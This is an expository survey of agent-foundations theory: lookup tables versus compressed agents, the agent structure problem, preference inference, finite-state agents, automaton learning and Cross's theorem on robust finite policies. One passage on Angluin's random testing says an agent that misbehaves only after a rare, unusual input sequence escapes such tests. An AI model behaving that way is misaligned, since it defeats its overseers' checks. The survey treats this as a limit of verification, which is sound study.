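Nobody could build either table. Block considers an estimate that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations. His main reply is that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a definition fails if something could conceivably meet it without being intelligent. But the size of the table matters a great deal for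 claims about agents that people actually build or meet.

Cifuentes calculated how fast the number of goals grows in the framework of Richens and colleagues. For goals of width 2, which offer a choice of two sequences, the number grows like 2^(2nm), where n is the depth and m is the number of state-action pairs. The experiment by Richens and colleagues had 20 states and 5 actions, so m is 100. A basic goal combines one of the 2^100 possible sets of these pairs with one of three times (now, next or eventually). That makes 3 × 2^100 basic goals and 243 × 2^500 sequences of five basic goals. There are about 29,500 × 2^1000 ways to choose two of these sequences.

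Even with a default action, more than 2^1000 rows remain, or about 10^301, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In about one in 36 of these goals, both sequences rule out the default as the first action, so almost all of those goals need their own rows. Even the corridor, with 13 states and 3 actions, has more than 10^117 goals of depth 5 and width 2. If any number of alternative sequences is allowed, as in the original theorem, the number of goals at depth 5 has more than 10^149 digits.

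A physical agent that is competent at all these goals therefore cannot be a table. Its program must be far shorter than the list of its answers, so it must exploit some regularity in them. The size argument does not determine which regularity, because many kinds would work. The program could store 2,000 transition probabilities and plan with them, or it could store a moderate number of answers and interpolate between them. A post titled *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* accepts that an infinite table could behave like an agent. It argues that, in practice, matching new situations to stored ones fails when interpolating from a small pool of examples cannot produce the best response. Where interpolation does work, a program can be compact and competent without planning.

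The size argument also requires competence at every goal of a given depth and width, but the theorem's proof needs far fewer goals. To estimate every transition in the 20-state environment from bets on 50 tries, a tester needs 51 values of k for each of 2,000 transitions, which is 102,000 goals. An engineer could store the right first move for each goal in a spreadsheet, and use another 2,000 rows to store how to get from each of the 20 states to each of the 100 state-action pairs. (These rows ignore most of the history, so the program is no longer quite a pure table.) A tester could extract a complete model of the environment from this spreadsheet, with the theorem's usual guarantee. So only the range of goals at which an agent succeeds can show that it has compressed anything, and being able to extract a model from it is no evidence of compression.

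### The agent structure problem

The agent structure problem is whether broadly competent agents, if they have to compress, must do so with the parts people associate with agents, such as a world model, a goal and a search process. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He warned that the question was not well specified, and mostly doubted that anyone could define the terms in a way that made the answer both true and useful. He tentatively defined an agent-like architecture as a system that has a world model and a goal, and searches for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

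Garrabrant did not accept a giant lookup table as a counterexample to his conjecture, because finding a table that works may require an agent. In the longer version of the conjecture, the agent-like architecture may be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to someone's attention. The last possibility covers a program that prints every possible table, since something still has to pick out the right one. A working table is also very unlikely to arise by chance. If an engineer filled the 102,000 rows of first moves by tossing a coin, the probability of getting them all right would be about one in 10^30,705.

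Block had already considered a conversation machine that arose by cosmic accident. He held that it would be as unintelligent as the one the programmers built, because its processing would be as simple. This is compatible with Garrabrant's view, since Block is asking what the machine is like now and Garrabrant is asking how it could have come to exist. A table's present mechanism is a better guide than its origin to what it will do on an input it has no row for, because the default action is the same whoever wrote the table.

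Including the history also makes the conjecture less informative about the program itself. A reader of Garrabrant's post brought up the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. One could say that the search happened during evolution, with the wasp's ancestors and their surroundings as the world model. This may keep the conjecture true, but then we can no longer infer much about what is inside the wasp from its agent-like behaviour.

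Garrabrant saw another difficulty in Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can examine a program and decide whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. He wanted a class of architectures that he could specify equally well by their code or by their behaviour, which seems to go against the spirit of the theorem. He thought a probabilistic statement covering a program's whole history might still work.

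John Wentworth, who had earlier strengthened the good regulator theorem, set out a narrower version in 2022. He wanted a theorem about systems that robustly steer distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. It would show that such a system very probably has an internal world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system becomes larger or more powerful. The world model and search process would have to be separate modules. The search process, for example, should take in a problem, return a plan, and have almost no other contact with the rest of the system. Wentworth would give no credit for theorems that establish only equivalent behaviour, including the good regulator theorem. He also would not accept a disproof based on Rice's theorem, because real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs.

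In reply, one reader described a program without such modules. It guesses at a world that fits the data, adjusts its plan slightly to suit that guess, discards the guess and repeats. In the long run its plan is as good as one based on an explicit model, but its memory never holds an overall picture of the world. The reader conceded that this generally takes more computation, and thought it would be interesting to prove that the most efficient version must keep modelling and planning separate. If such a proof exists, it will need an assumption about how much computation a program uses, which a policy does not specify.

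According to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, Wentworth's version and the bounty he offered for progress made the question better known. Altair tries to make it quantitative in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. Each policy has an internal state, runs for T steps in every environment of some class, and gets an overall score from a performance measure. The environments have to be varied, because if they were all mazes without loops, a policy that kept to the left wall would always get out despite having none of the parts of an agent.

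Altair then discards all policies that score too low or take too long to describe. The length limit is meant to remove lookup tables, whose size grows exponentially with time. Altair expects the remaining policies to become more agent-like as T and the required score rise and the length limit falls. The desired theorem would use a system's size, running time and performance to derive a lower bound on how much agent-like structure it has.

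Some of the obstacles are technical. If the length limit is too low, no policy performs well, so the limit must be high enough to allow at least one real agent. For a fixed T there are only finitely many possible scores, so a required score that keeps rising eventually rules out every policy. Altair therefore proposes measuring how far each policy falls short of the ideal score instead. The answer may also depend on the order of the limits.

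The work stops short of a theorem because its main terms are undefined. The statement needs one number for how agent-like a program's structure is, perhaps zero for lookup tables, and another for how well the program performs. Altair says only what kind of quantity each would be, and does not call the result a conjecture because it is not yet a mathematical statement that could be true or false.

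A definition would still leave some problems, because a short program isn't necessarily an agent. In the corridor, the digit rule is shorter than any program with a map and a search procedure, and it does at least as well. A strict length limit would therefore keep the digit rule and exclude the search program. The environments would have to be varied enough that no simple rule of this kind could succeed in all of them. Altair also suggests excluding tables by requiring success in ever larger classes of environments, and the 2026 theorem on finite policies uses a similar idea.

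Dovetail argues that finding out whether competent behaviour implies agent-like structure would be useful either way. If it does, developers could tell from a system's performance how agent-like it must be. If it doesn't, there could be systems that are reliable across many environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects these to be less dangerous. That expectation is doubtful, because a lookup table copied from a dangerous agent would do the same harm on every input it covers.

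### Reading beliefs and goals into behaviour

An observer can also attribute beliefs and goals to an agent without claiming that it has parts that store them. Representation theorems, such as Savage's (1954), give conditions under which this works. If a person's preferences among all possible acts satisfy Savage's axioms, an observer can describe that person as maximising expected utility, with a unique set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique up to its scale.

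These "as if" beliefs need not be true. Richens and colleagues point out that it may be possible to fit a world model and a utility function even to a random policy, which requires no knowledge of the world. Their theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, whereas Savage's axioms require only that the agent's preferences be consistent. But those preferences must rank all acts, and a policy reveals only the act the agent likes best.

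An agent's bets determine its beliefs uniquely only if we assume something about its values. For example, one bettor might put the chance of rain at 0.6 and value money equally in all weathers. Another might put it at 0.3, but value money twice as much as the first bettor does when it rains and four-sevenths as much when it doesn't. Probability times value is the same for both bettors in each kind of weather, so they make the same bets. Savage's theorem selects the first description because it assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state.

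In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied agents that may also plan badly. They split a policy into a reward function, which says what the agent wants, and a planner, which is any rule, good or bad, for turning a reward function into behaviour. Because the planner can be anything, every policy is compatible with every reward function. The robot that heads for the bay in every cell may plan well and want to charge. It may want to stay out of the bays but always choose the worst action for doing so. Or it may want nothing and just follow the digit rule. All three descriptions predict the same moves in all twelve cells, so no amount of watching the robot can show which is right.

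Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest description does not solve the problem. Any planner and reward function that together produce a policy also provide a way to write that policy down, so the pair can be simpler than the policy by at most a small constant. The description in which the robot wants nothing comes close to this minimum, because its planner is just the policy with an instruction to ignore the reward. Simplicity also fails to separate good planning from perverse planning, because reversing both the reward and the planner's use of it adds only a few words to the description. A true account of a person, with their particular biases, may well be longer than these false ones. Telling goals from mistakes therefore requires further assumptions that observed behaviour cannot supply.

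An assistant that chose the wrong description could do damage. If it decided that the robot wanted to stay out of the bays, it would try to help by locking the doors. The world-model theorem avoids this problem because the tester sets the goal and the theorem assumes that the agent is competent. When the goal is unknown, the mechanism may provide some of the missing evidence. For example, an engineer who opens the search program can see that it tries actions on its map and stops when it finds one that ends in a charging bay.

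### The reply that only behaviour matters

Some philosophers deny that any of these hidden differences matter. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved in exactly the ways essential to a speaker would deserve as much as a human to be credited with implicit knowledge of the language. Block reports a similar reply from defenders of functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal roles. They say that a best friend who turned out to have a bizarre mechanism in his head would be no less intelligent, because the difference would not affect anything he did or could do. Functionalism does not strictly require this reply, because causal roles include the effects of internal states on one another, which differ greatly between a table and a planner.

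Block also discusses a compromise, supported by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that averts an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that this concedes his point because it adds a condition on internal processing. That condition is a structural assumption, and Block doubts it is the right one. Requiring the method only to postpone the explosion might let a cleverly compressed table count as intelligent, while requiring it to avoid the explosion altogether might exclude people. Block also imagines a computer that calculates how every particle in a person's body will move and uses this to give the answers that person would give. It might need no explosive search, but Block thinks it arguably would not be intelligent.

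No theorem is likely to settle what the word "intelligent" should cover, but mechanism matters for prediction because nobody observes all of an agent's possible behaviour. A tester who had given the 20-state agent a billion goals a second since the beginning of the universe would have tried fewer than 10^27 of its more than 10^301 goals of depth 5 and width 2. The number of goals rules out a complete test, just as it rules out a complete table. *Behavior versus structure* warns that agent-like behaviour on the tested goals need not continue on the others. What the agent does on those untested goals depends on its mechanism.

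Two programs with the same policy can still differ in running time and length, which depend on the algorithm and not on the function it computes. They can also respond differently to repairs. Suppose builders move the charging bay of cell 5 to the other side of the corridor. In a search program with a map of all twelve cells, an engineer can correct the entry for cell 5, and the program will then find the right move for any goal that involves that cell. In a table that covers many goals, the engineer has to correct every row in which the best action depends on that bay. If someone edits a single entry in each program, their policies will no longer match, and the difference can't be predicted from the policy they shared. If behaviour after a repair also counts as possible behaviour, the policy is no longer a complete description of what the agent could do.

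## Agents as finite-state machines

The mildest structural assumption about an agent is that its memory is finite. Every physical computer meets this assumption, because it has a fixed number of memory cells, each with a fixed number of settings, and therefore finitely many possible states. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott (1959) preferred finite machines to Turing machines because they thought the Turing machine's unlimited tape made it an unrealistic model of actual computers. They wrote that a real machine may have billions of internal states, but that for the theory it matters only that the number is finite.

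Under this assumption, a policy determines which histories the agent must distinguish in memory and how many internal states it needs to do so.

### The parts of a finite-state agent

A finite-state agent consists of:

- a finite set of internal states, including a start state;
- a finite set of observations and a finite set of actions;
- an output rule, act(q, o), which gives the agent's action when it is in state q and observes o;
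- an update rule, next(q, o), which gives the state it moves to.

The two rules never change, and the agent carries only its internal state from one step to the next. The robot with the broken number reader, which alternates between moving left and right, is a finite-state agent with two states. In the state "left next", it moves left whatever it observes and switches to "right next", where it moves right whatever it observes and switches back. The agent can receive a goal as its first observation if there are only finitely many goals.

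Engineers call this design a Mealy machine, after George Mealy, who developed a formal method for designing such circuits in *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits* (1955). In a Moore machine, the action depends only on the state the machine has just entered. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* shows how to convert each kind into the other. Turning a Mealy machine into a Moore machine requires splitting each state into one copy for each action the machine might take on entering it, so a machine with 10 states and 3 actions may need up to 30 states. The reverse conversion needs no extra states.

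Vardhan compares the two designs to a choice AI developers face about whether to let actions depend directly on raw observations or only on a processed internal representation. Each design can reproduce everything the other does, so nobody can tell from an agent's behaviour which one it uses.

### Which policies need only finite memory

Vardhan considers any rule that assigns a sequence of actions to every sequence of observations, and proves that a finite-state agent can implement the rule if and only if:

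1. the rule gives exactly one action per observation;
2. it never revises past actions when new observations arrive;
3. it sorts all observation histories into finitely many classes, where the histories in a class have the same future.

Two histories have the same future if the agent would respond to any further observations with the same actions after either of them. Grouping histories by their future gives the alternating robot two classes, histories of even length and histories of odd length.

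A rule can meet the first condition but break the second. In Vardhan's example, the first action depends on whether the total number of observations is even or odd, which no agent could know when it acts. A deterministic policy gives the next action for each history, so it always meets the first two conditions, and only the third separates finite-state agents from other deterministic agents.

For the first direction of the proof, suppose a finite-state agent implements the rule. If two histories leave it in the same internal state, it will respond identically to whatever comes next, so the histories have the same future. There are therefore no more classes than states. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, a machine with one state for each class can implement the rule. From the class of history h, observation o leads to the class of h followed by o, and the machine takes the action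 the rule gives at that point. The choice of h within its class doesn't matter, because all histories in a class have the same future. By the first direction, no machine with fewer states can implement the rule.

The idea dates from the 1950s and is known as the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Rabin and Scott printed a version by John Myhill and another by Anil Nerode, both for machines that read a string of symbols and then answer yes or no. In Nerode's version, two strings are equivalent if adding the same ending to both always produces the same answer. A finite machine can give the right answers exactly when there are finitely many classes of equivalent strings, and the number of classes is the smallest number of states it needs. Myhill's version compares strings after adding symbols at both ends, so it can separate strings that Nerode's treats as equivalent. A machine with three states can have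 up to 27 of Myhill's classes but at most three of Nerode's. Vardhan replaces the final yes or no with an action at every step, which turns the result into a theorem about policies with little change to the mathematics.

Finite-state agents are also a broader class than the definition suggests. They can match the behavior of a finite machine that keeps a complete log of its observations and reads back and forth through it before each action. Rabin and Scott showed this for machines that answer yes or no: any answer that a finite machine can reach by rereading its input, another can reach in a single pass. The result extends to agents because one can treat each action as a separate yes-or-no question about the history. It holds only if the agent cannot write in the log or store information in its surroundings.

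### Remainders and perfect squares

Suppose an agent reads a binary number one digit at a time, starting from the left, and after each digit reports the remainder when the number so far is divided by 3. Adding a digit b to the end of a number doubles it and adds b, so if the old remainder is r, the new one is the remainder when 2r + b is divided by 3. For the input 101, the agent sees the numbers 1, 2 and 5, and reports 1, 2 and 2. It needs to remember only the current remainder, so three states are enough. It cannot use fewer, because if the next digit is 0, it must report 0, 2 or 1 depending on whether the current remainder is 0, 1 or 2.

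For division by 4, two states are enough, although there are four possible remainders. From remainder 0, the next digit leads to remainder 0 or 1. From remainder 2, doubling gives 4, which leaves no remainder, so the next digit again leads to 0 or 1. Remainders 0 and 2 can therefore share a state, and so can 1 and 3. This works because the remainder depends only on the last two binary digits. The agent is reading the last digit, so it has to remember only the one before.

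Vardhan states that division by k gives k classes for every k, but this is true only for odd k. For even k there are k/2, because r and r + k/2 lead to the same next remainder. A Moore machine does need k states, since its state alone must determine which of the k remainders it outputs.

Another of Vardhan's machines has more states than it needs for the same reason. The agent reports whether the latest letter is a particular one and whether the count of some letter so far has a given remainder. The machine stores the remainder and the latest letter. With remainders modulo 5 and an alphabet of four letters, that makes 25 states, including those for "no letter yet". Five are enough, because the agent observes the latest letter when it acts, so the machine only has to store the remainder.

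No finite machine can report after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is a perfect square. Suppose one history contains three 1s and another contains five. One more 1 brings the totals to 4, which is a square, and 6, which is not, so the machine must be in different states after the two histories. The same argument works for any two different counts. Adding enough 1s brings the smaller count to a square m², with m large enough that the gap to the next square, 2m + 1, exceeds the difference between the counts. The larger count then falls between the two squares. Each count therefore needs its own state, and there are infinitely many counts. Rabin and Scott prove that a finite machine also cannot check whether the runs of 0s on either side of a 1 are equally long.

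### What the smallest machine shows about a mechanism

The machine built from the classes is the minimal machine for its policy, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. In any machine that implements the policy, each reachable state belongs to exactly one class, since all histories that lead to it have the same future. If the machine has only as many states as there are classes, the states and classes match one to one. The policy fixes the action and the next class for every observation, so this machine also has the same rules as the one built from the classes.

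A policy can therefore determine a definite structure, which a black-box description alone does not guarantee. Any larger machine with the same policy also contains that structure, in the sense that grouping its reachable states into classes recovers the minimal machine. Any mechanism for a policy with 1,000 classes must have at least 1,000 distinguishable internal states, which requires at least 10 bits of memory. Nayebi's theorem gives a similar conclusion from the failure rate of agents that bet on their observations. The finite-state result is exact, but it requires knowing the whole policy.

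The structure does not have to be visible in the mechanism. A programmer might well write the division-by-4 agent with four states, and no one could detect the two unnecessary ones from its behaviour. Even a mechanism with no unnecessary states may organise them in a way that the minimal machine does not show. For example, a box could hold 20 bits in a ring and display one of them, with one button that rotates the ring by a place and another that flips the displayed bit. The minimal machine has 2^20 states, or just over a million, but an engineer who opened the box would find only 20 stored bits.

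In *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, Rivest and Schapire developed a description that suits such machines better. They group tests instead of histories, and treat two tests as equivalent if they give the same result from every state. In the ring, any series of button presses ends by displaying one of the 20 original bits or its opposite, so there are only 40 classes of tests. They show that the number of classes can be as small as the logarithm of the number of states.

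The minimal machine also describes only what an agent remembers between steps, not how it computes each action. When the robot in the corridor has a working number reader, a table with all twelve rows, the digit rule and a search over a complete map all choose each move from the current cell alone. If they also make the same move in the charging bay, they have the same one-state minimal machine. So we cannot tell from the theorem whether the robot contains a map. A world model appears in the minimal machine only if the agent updates it from experience and the updates affect its later actions.

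### Experiments on a sealed machine

So far we have assumed that the whole policy is known. In *Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines* (1956), Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about a machine by pressing its buttons and recording its outputs, without opening it. He proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows nothing else about it, because another machine could behave identically for the length of the experiment and differently afterwards.

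Every finite record of a deterministic agent's behaviour fits some finite-state agent. That agent can have one state for each point in the record and a default action for everything beyond it, which makes its policy a lookup table. For example, a finite machine that counts to a million would fit a log of the perfect-square agent's first million actions. So no observation can refute the assumption that an agent is finite, and the assumption alone places no constraint on the agent's next action. It rules something out only if the behaviour continues forever or the number of states is limited.

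If the assumption limits the number of states, a short record can be enough to refute it. Suppose the perfect-square agent is claimed to have at most ten states, and a tester shows it only 1s. It reports a square after the 25th, then reports "no" ten times, then reports a square again after the 36th. At least one state must report a square, so a ten-state machine would have at most nine states for the ten "no" reports and would have to repeat one of them. Because every observation is the same, it would then cycle through the same "no" states forever and never report a square again. Thirty-six observations are therefore enough to prove that the agent has more than ten states.

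If the limit on the number of states is correct, finite testing can determine the whole policy. Rabin and Scott proved that if two machines differ, they give different answers to some string shorter than the product of their numbers of states. A method like Moore's gives a better bound. It takes two machines with at most n states each and groups all their states by how they respond to every test of one observation, then two, and so on. Once an increase in length splits no group, no further increase will. There can be at most 2n groups, so the splitting ends by length 2n − 1. For n = 10, two machines that agree on all tests of 19 observations also agree on all longer tests. If there are two possible observations and the tester can restart the agent, running these tests takes 2^19, or 524,288, runs.

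A tester who only wants to know whether the agent will ever take a particular action needs far fewer runs. The shortest route to any state never visits a state twice, so it takes at most nine observations to get a ten-state agent into a state where it might take the action, and one more to trigger it. Testing all 1,024 sequences of ten observations is therefore enough to show whether any history, however long, would lead the agent to take the action.

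The ability to restart the agent matters because a test may destroy the information it was meant to find. For example, suppose a box has three states, A, B and C, two buttons and a light. The first button turns on the light only in C, and moves the box to A if it was in A or B. The second turns on the light only in B and C, and moves the box to C if it was in either of those states. Each button can leave two possible starting states, and when it does, the box ends up in the same state from both. So no sequence of presses always reveals the starting state, even though some test distinguishes any two states. Moore proved that such machines exist and compared this limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. An experimenter with two copies of the box in the same starting state could identify that state by pressing a different button on each.

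### Learning a machine by asking questions

Trying every sequence becomes impractical because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of states. In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) showed that a learner can learn the machine far more efficiently with help from a teacher who knows it. In a membership query, the learner gives the teacher a string and asks for the machine's output. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or provides a counterexample, which is a string on which the proposed machine is wrong.

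Angluin's method, called L*, looks for histories with different futures. Applied to the agent that reports remainders after division by 3, it would fill in a table like this one:

| Digits so far | Report if the next digit is 0 | Report if the next digit is 1 | Provisional state |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | first |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | second |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | third |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | first |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | first |
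| 100 | 2 | 0 | second |
| 101 | 1 | 2 | third |

The learner treats histories with identical rows as the same state. The first three rows all differ, so they represent three states. The other four rows show where these states lead when another digit arrives, and each matches one of the first three. The learner can therefore propose a three-state machine after 14 questions about individual strings, and in this case the proposal is correct. When a proposal is wrong, the counterexample shows that two histories with identical rows have different futures, and the learner adds rows or columns that separate them. Each correction leads to at least one new state, so the process must end when the proposal has as many states as the minimal machine.

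Angluin (1988) summarises the result in *Queries and Concept Learning*, giving a running time that is polynomial in the number of states of the minimal machine and the length of the longest counterexample. The method works because each state of the minimal machine corresponds to one class of futures. Fisman calls this correspondence the residuality property in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*. Learning methods generally rely on this property, so it is harder to extend the method to more compact representations or to machines that judge infinitely long sequences.

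The method depends on the teacher more than the small example suggests. Consider a combination lock that opens only after one string of 20 binary digits. A machine that accepts only this string needs just 22 states. Almost every string produces the answer "no", so a learner would see identical rows and propose a machine that rejects every string. The teacher's only possible counterexample is the combination. If the teacher just says "wrong" without giving the counterexample, each question can eliminate only one combination, and Angluin proves that the learner may need 2^20 − 1 questions, or 1,048,575. Adding 20 digits to the combination adds only 20 states but raises the number of questions to about a trillion.

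Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, notes that if a learner can ask only about individual strings, knowing a limit on the number of states guarantees that testing will eventually finish, but it may still take far too long. Angluin also proves that equivalence queries alone are not enough for learning in polynomial time, because an unhelpful teacher can always choose counterexamples that eliminate only a tiny fraction of the remaining candidates. Neither result depends on unproven assumptions about what computers can do efficiently.

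Someone testing a real agent rarely has a teacher who can supply counterexamples. Angluin suggests testing each proposal on randomly chosen strings instead. A proposal that is wrong on at least 1% of strings would pass 300 random tests less than 5% of the time, so one that passes is probably accurate for most strings drawn in the same way. This guarantee is useful if the agent will meet similar inputs in use. For the lock, "never opens" is wrong about only one 20-digit string in a million, so it would almost certainly pass, and by this standard it should. But the guarantee does not cover someone who knows the combination and enters it on purpose. The same problem arises with an agent that behaves badly only after one long and unusual sequence of observations, and assuming that the agent is a small finite machine does not help a tester find that sequence.

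### Satisfying a specification and realising it exactly

A designer usually starts with a specification of what an agent may do, which may allow many different policies. Vardhan treats a specification as a list of the action sequences allowed after each observation history, and distinguishes three ways a set of agents can match it. The set weakly enforces the specification if, for every history, at least one agent responds with an allowed sequence. It strongly enforces the specification if, for every history, the agents together produce all the allowed sequences. It realises the specification if they also never produce a disallowed sequence.

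One of Vardhan's examples requires that, after n steps, exactly half the actions have been 1s, rounding down when n is odd. A single two-state agent that alternates between 0 and 1 always complies, so it weakly enforces this specification. However, no finite set of deterministic agents strongly enforces it, because each agent produces only one sequence, while the number of allowed sequences grows from 252 after 10 steps to 184,756 after 20.

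Vardhan separates strong enforcement from realisation with a specification whose only allowed sequence after n steps is n − 1 zeros followed by a 1. For every n, some finite-state agent counts to n and produces the right sequence, so the set of all finite-state agents strongly enforces the specification. No single one does so for every n, so no set of them realises it. Vardhan attributes this to finite memory, but an agent with unlimited memory would also fail, because the specification breaks the rule against revising past actions. The first action must be 1 if the run ends after one step and 0 if it continues.

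Memory does make the difference for the perfect-square agent. Suppose the specification allows only the correct reports. For any particular history, a finite machine that counts far enough gives those reports, so finite-state agents strongly enforce this specification too. But no finite machine gives the correct reports for all histories, because each eventually runs out of states. An agent with an unlimited counter would realise the specification exactly.

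## What robust performance implies about a finite-state agent

A policy determines its minimal machine, but nobody has the whole policy of a complicated agent. In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, Winter Cross derives a feature that an agent's automaton must have from much less information, how fast the agent's successes add up as its environment grows. The theorem is a first step towards solving the agent structure problem, the question of whether competent behaviour requires the internal parts of an agent.

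### Success in a growing environment

Suppose a robot is in a corridor whose cells are numbered by their distance from the exit, which is cell 0. Its only goal is to reach the exit eventually. It must go left in odd-numbered cells and right in even-numbered ones. A correct move takes it one cell closer to the exit, while a wrong move drops it into a pit and ends the run.

Let Eₙ be the corridor with cells 0 to n and the pit. The sequence E₁, E₂, E₃, … is the kind Cross studies. Each environment is a finite controlled Markov process that contains every state and transition of the one before. No transition leads from a smaller environment into the part that a larger one adds, so a run from cell 5 goes the same way in a corridor of 5,000 cells as in a corridor of five.

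Each environment also has a finite set of goals, which includes the goals of all the smaller ones. A starting state and a goal together form the initial conditions of a run. The performance of a policy π in Eₙ is its total success over all of them:

Perfₙ(π) = Σ P(success | π, s, g), summed over all starting states s and goals g in Eₙ.

This total never falls as n grows, because every term in it reappears in the next environment. At worst it levels off, and at best it grows as fast as the number of initial conditions. The policy's robustness is the total's growth rate. Growth matters because a large enough lookup table can get arbitrarily close to optimal in any single finite environment.

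In the corridor, a robot that always goes left succeeds only if it starts in cell 1 or at the exit, so its total is 2 however long the corridor is. A robot that always goes right succeeds only from the exit. A perfect policy succeeds from all n + 1 cells.

### Why a lookup table falls behind

A lookup-table policy lists actions for finitely many inputs and takes one default action, d, on all others. Each input consists of the whole history and the initial conditions, so each row of the table belongs to one starting state and one goal. Let I be the finite set of initial conditions that appear in the table. We then divide the total success into two parts.

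Runs with initial conditions in I contribute at most 1 each, so at most |I| altogether. In every other run, no row ever applies, because the starting state and goal remain part of the input from the first step to the last. The policy therefore takes its default action throughout and does exactly as well as the constant policy π_d, which always takes action d. This gives

Perfₙ(table) ≤ |I| + Perfₙ(π_d).

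The number |I| stays the same as the environment grows, so a table can beat its own default action by at most a constant.

Suppose an engineer builds a table with the default "left" that gets the robot out from every cell up to 8. The table needs a row for each even cell on each route. The route from cell 8 needs rows for the histories ending in cells 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the routes from all the starting cells need 16 rows in total. The robot now succeeds from nine cells, which equals the bound. Seven of these are starting cells in the table, and the other two are cells from which "left" works without a row. From cell 9, the default correctly takes the robot to cell 8, but the table has no row for a history that began in cell 9, so the robot goes left again and falls into the pit. In every longer corridor, the number of cells from which it succeeds is still nine.

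A two-state machine does far better if the encoded input ends with the current cell's number in binary. It can enter its "left" state whenever it reads a 1 and its "right" state whenever it reads a 0, which lets it succeed from every cell of every corridor.

The bound is also useful for a single corridor. With 1,000 cells besides the exit, a perfect policy scores 1,001 and no constant policy scores more than 2. A perfect table must therefore have rows for at least 999 starting cells. If the default is "left", a perfect table needs 250,000 rows.

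### From two actions to loops

If a policy is more robust than every constant policy, then by the bound it is not a lookup table. So whichever action is chosen as the default, the policy assigns other actions to infinitely many inputs. Since there are only finitely many actions, the policy must assign each of at least two actions to infinitely many inputs.

That much holds for any mechanism, but Cross then assumes that a finite automaton computes the policy. Before each action, the automaton reads the encoded input symbol by symbol, and the state in which it stops determines the action. An automaton with N states that reads N or more symbols must visit some state twice. The symbols it reads between the two visits take it around a loop, and repeating them any number of times does not change where it ends up. Any infinite set of inputs over a finite alphabet includes some longer than N symbols.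 So for each of the two actions, there is a path from the initial state, around a loop, to a state with that action.

The automaton for a table also has a loop, because any input longer than the table's longest entry takes it to a default state, or sink, that it never leaves. The automaton for a robust policy must contain more than this loop.

According to Cross, the agent must contain at least two distinct loops, because the two routes end in states with different actions. This does not follow. For example, a machine with two states, "left" and "right", might switch state with every symbol it reads. Infinitely many inputs end in each state, but the machine has only one loop, which passes through both.

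This machine can even be perfect in the corridor, because the theorem allows any encoding that gives different inputs different strings. An encoder could turn each input into a row of identical strokes, with a different number of strokes for each input, odd when the current cell is odd and even when it is even. The single loop then produces the correct action every time.

A slightly weaker conclusion holds, and it still separates robust policies from lookup tables. The automaton must have either two loops that lead to different actions, or one loop from which it can still reach at least two actions. Otherwise every loop would lead only to the same action, so every input of N or more symbols would receive that action and the policy would be a lookup table. The machine that counts strokes has a loop of the second kind. A machine that chooses its action from the first symbol and ignores the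 rest has two loops of the first kind, one for each action.

### When a constant action does well enough

In a variant of this example, a row of n separate rooms replaces the corridor. The robot makes one move in each room, and "left" is correct only in the odd-numbered rooms. With 1,000 rooms, a perfect policy scores 1,000 and a robot that always goes left scores 500. Both totals grow in proportion to n, so the perfect policy is no more robust than the constant one, and the theorem implies nothing about its automaton. Cross accepts that a constant policy may be very robust in some environments, but expects more complex policies to do better in structured ones.

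The bound behind the theorem is more useful here than the theorem itself. A table with the default "left" and correct rows for 100 even-numbered rooms scores 600 out of 1,000, and it never leads the constant policy by more than 100, however many rooms there are. The perfect policy's lead is half the number of rooms, which eventually exceeds any fixed number, so the perfect policy cannot be a table. The theorem therefore needs only the weaker premise that the policy's lead over each constant policy grows without limit, even if both scores grow at the same rate. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

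Nayebi handles constant policies differently, through the choice of tests. The theorems on betting under partial observation assume that each of the two bets is clearly better in some fixed share of cases. Without that condition, an agent that always placed the same bet could have a very low failure rate while distinguishing nothing.

A bad policy can also have the same growth rate as a perfect one. A robot that escapes from only one starting cell in every thousand has a total of about n/1,000, which grows in proportion to n. It therefore counts as equally robust, and its automaton must have the same kind of loops. The theorem requires very little competence, so its conclusion applies to many policies that perform poorly.

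### What the proof depends on

The environments don't have to be nested. Cross notes that the same proof works for one finite environment with a growing set of goals, and that a slightly altered proof works for a sequence of separate environments. The input must identify the starting state and the goal, because otherwise one row could serve an unlimited number of runs.

Suppose every room has a left-hand door into the same hall, and the exit is on the right of the hall. Any other move leads to the pit. A robot that always goes left fails in the hall, and one that always goes right fails in every room. The rule "go right in the hall and left everywhere else" succeeds from every room, however many there are.

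By the theorem's definition, that rule is not a lookup table, although most programmers would call it a table with one row. This is because the row applies to infinitely many histories, one for each room where the robot might have started. "Structure" in the theorem's sense is therefore any tendency to treat different inputs alike because they share a feature, even if that feature is just the robot's current location.

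The freedom to choose an encoding is a more serious problem. An encoder could append the correct action to the string for each input. Different inputs would still get different strings, and an automaton with one state per action could compute any policy by copying the last symbol. It could even compute policies that no finite machine could compute from a plain list of observations, such as reporting whether the number of 1s so far is a perfect square. Assuming a finite automaton therefore restricts an agent only if the encoding is simple and fixed in advance.

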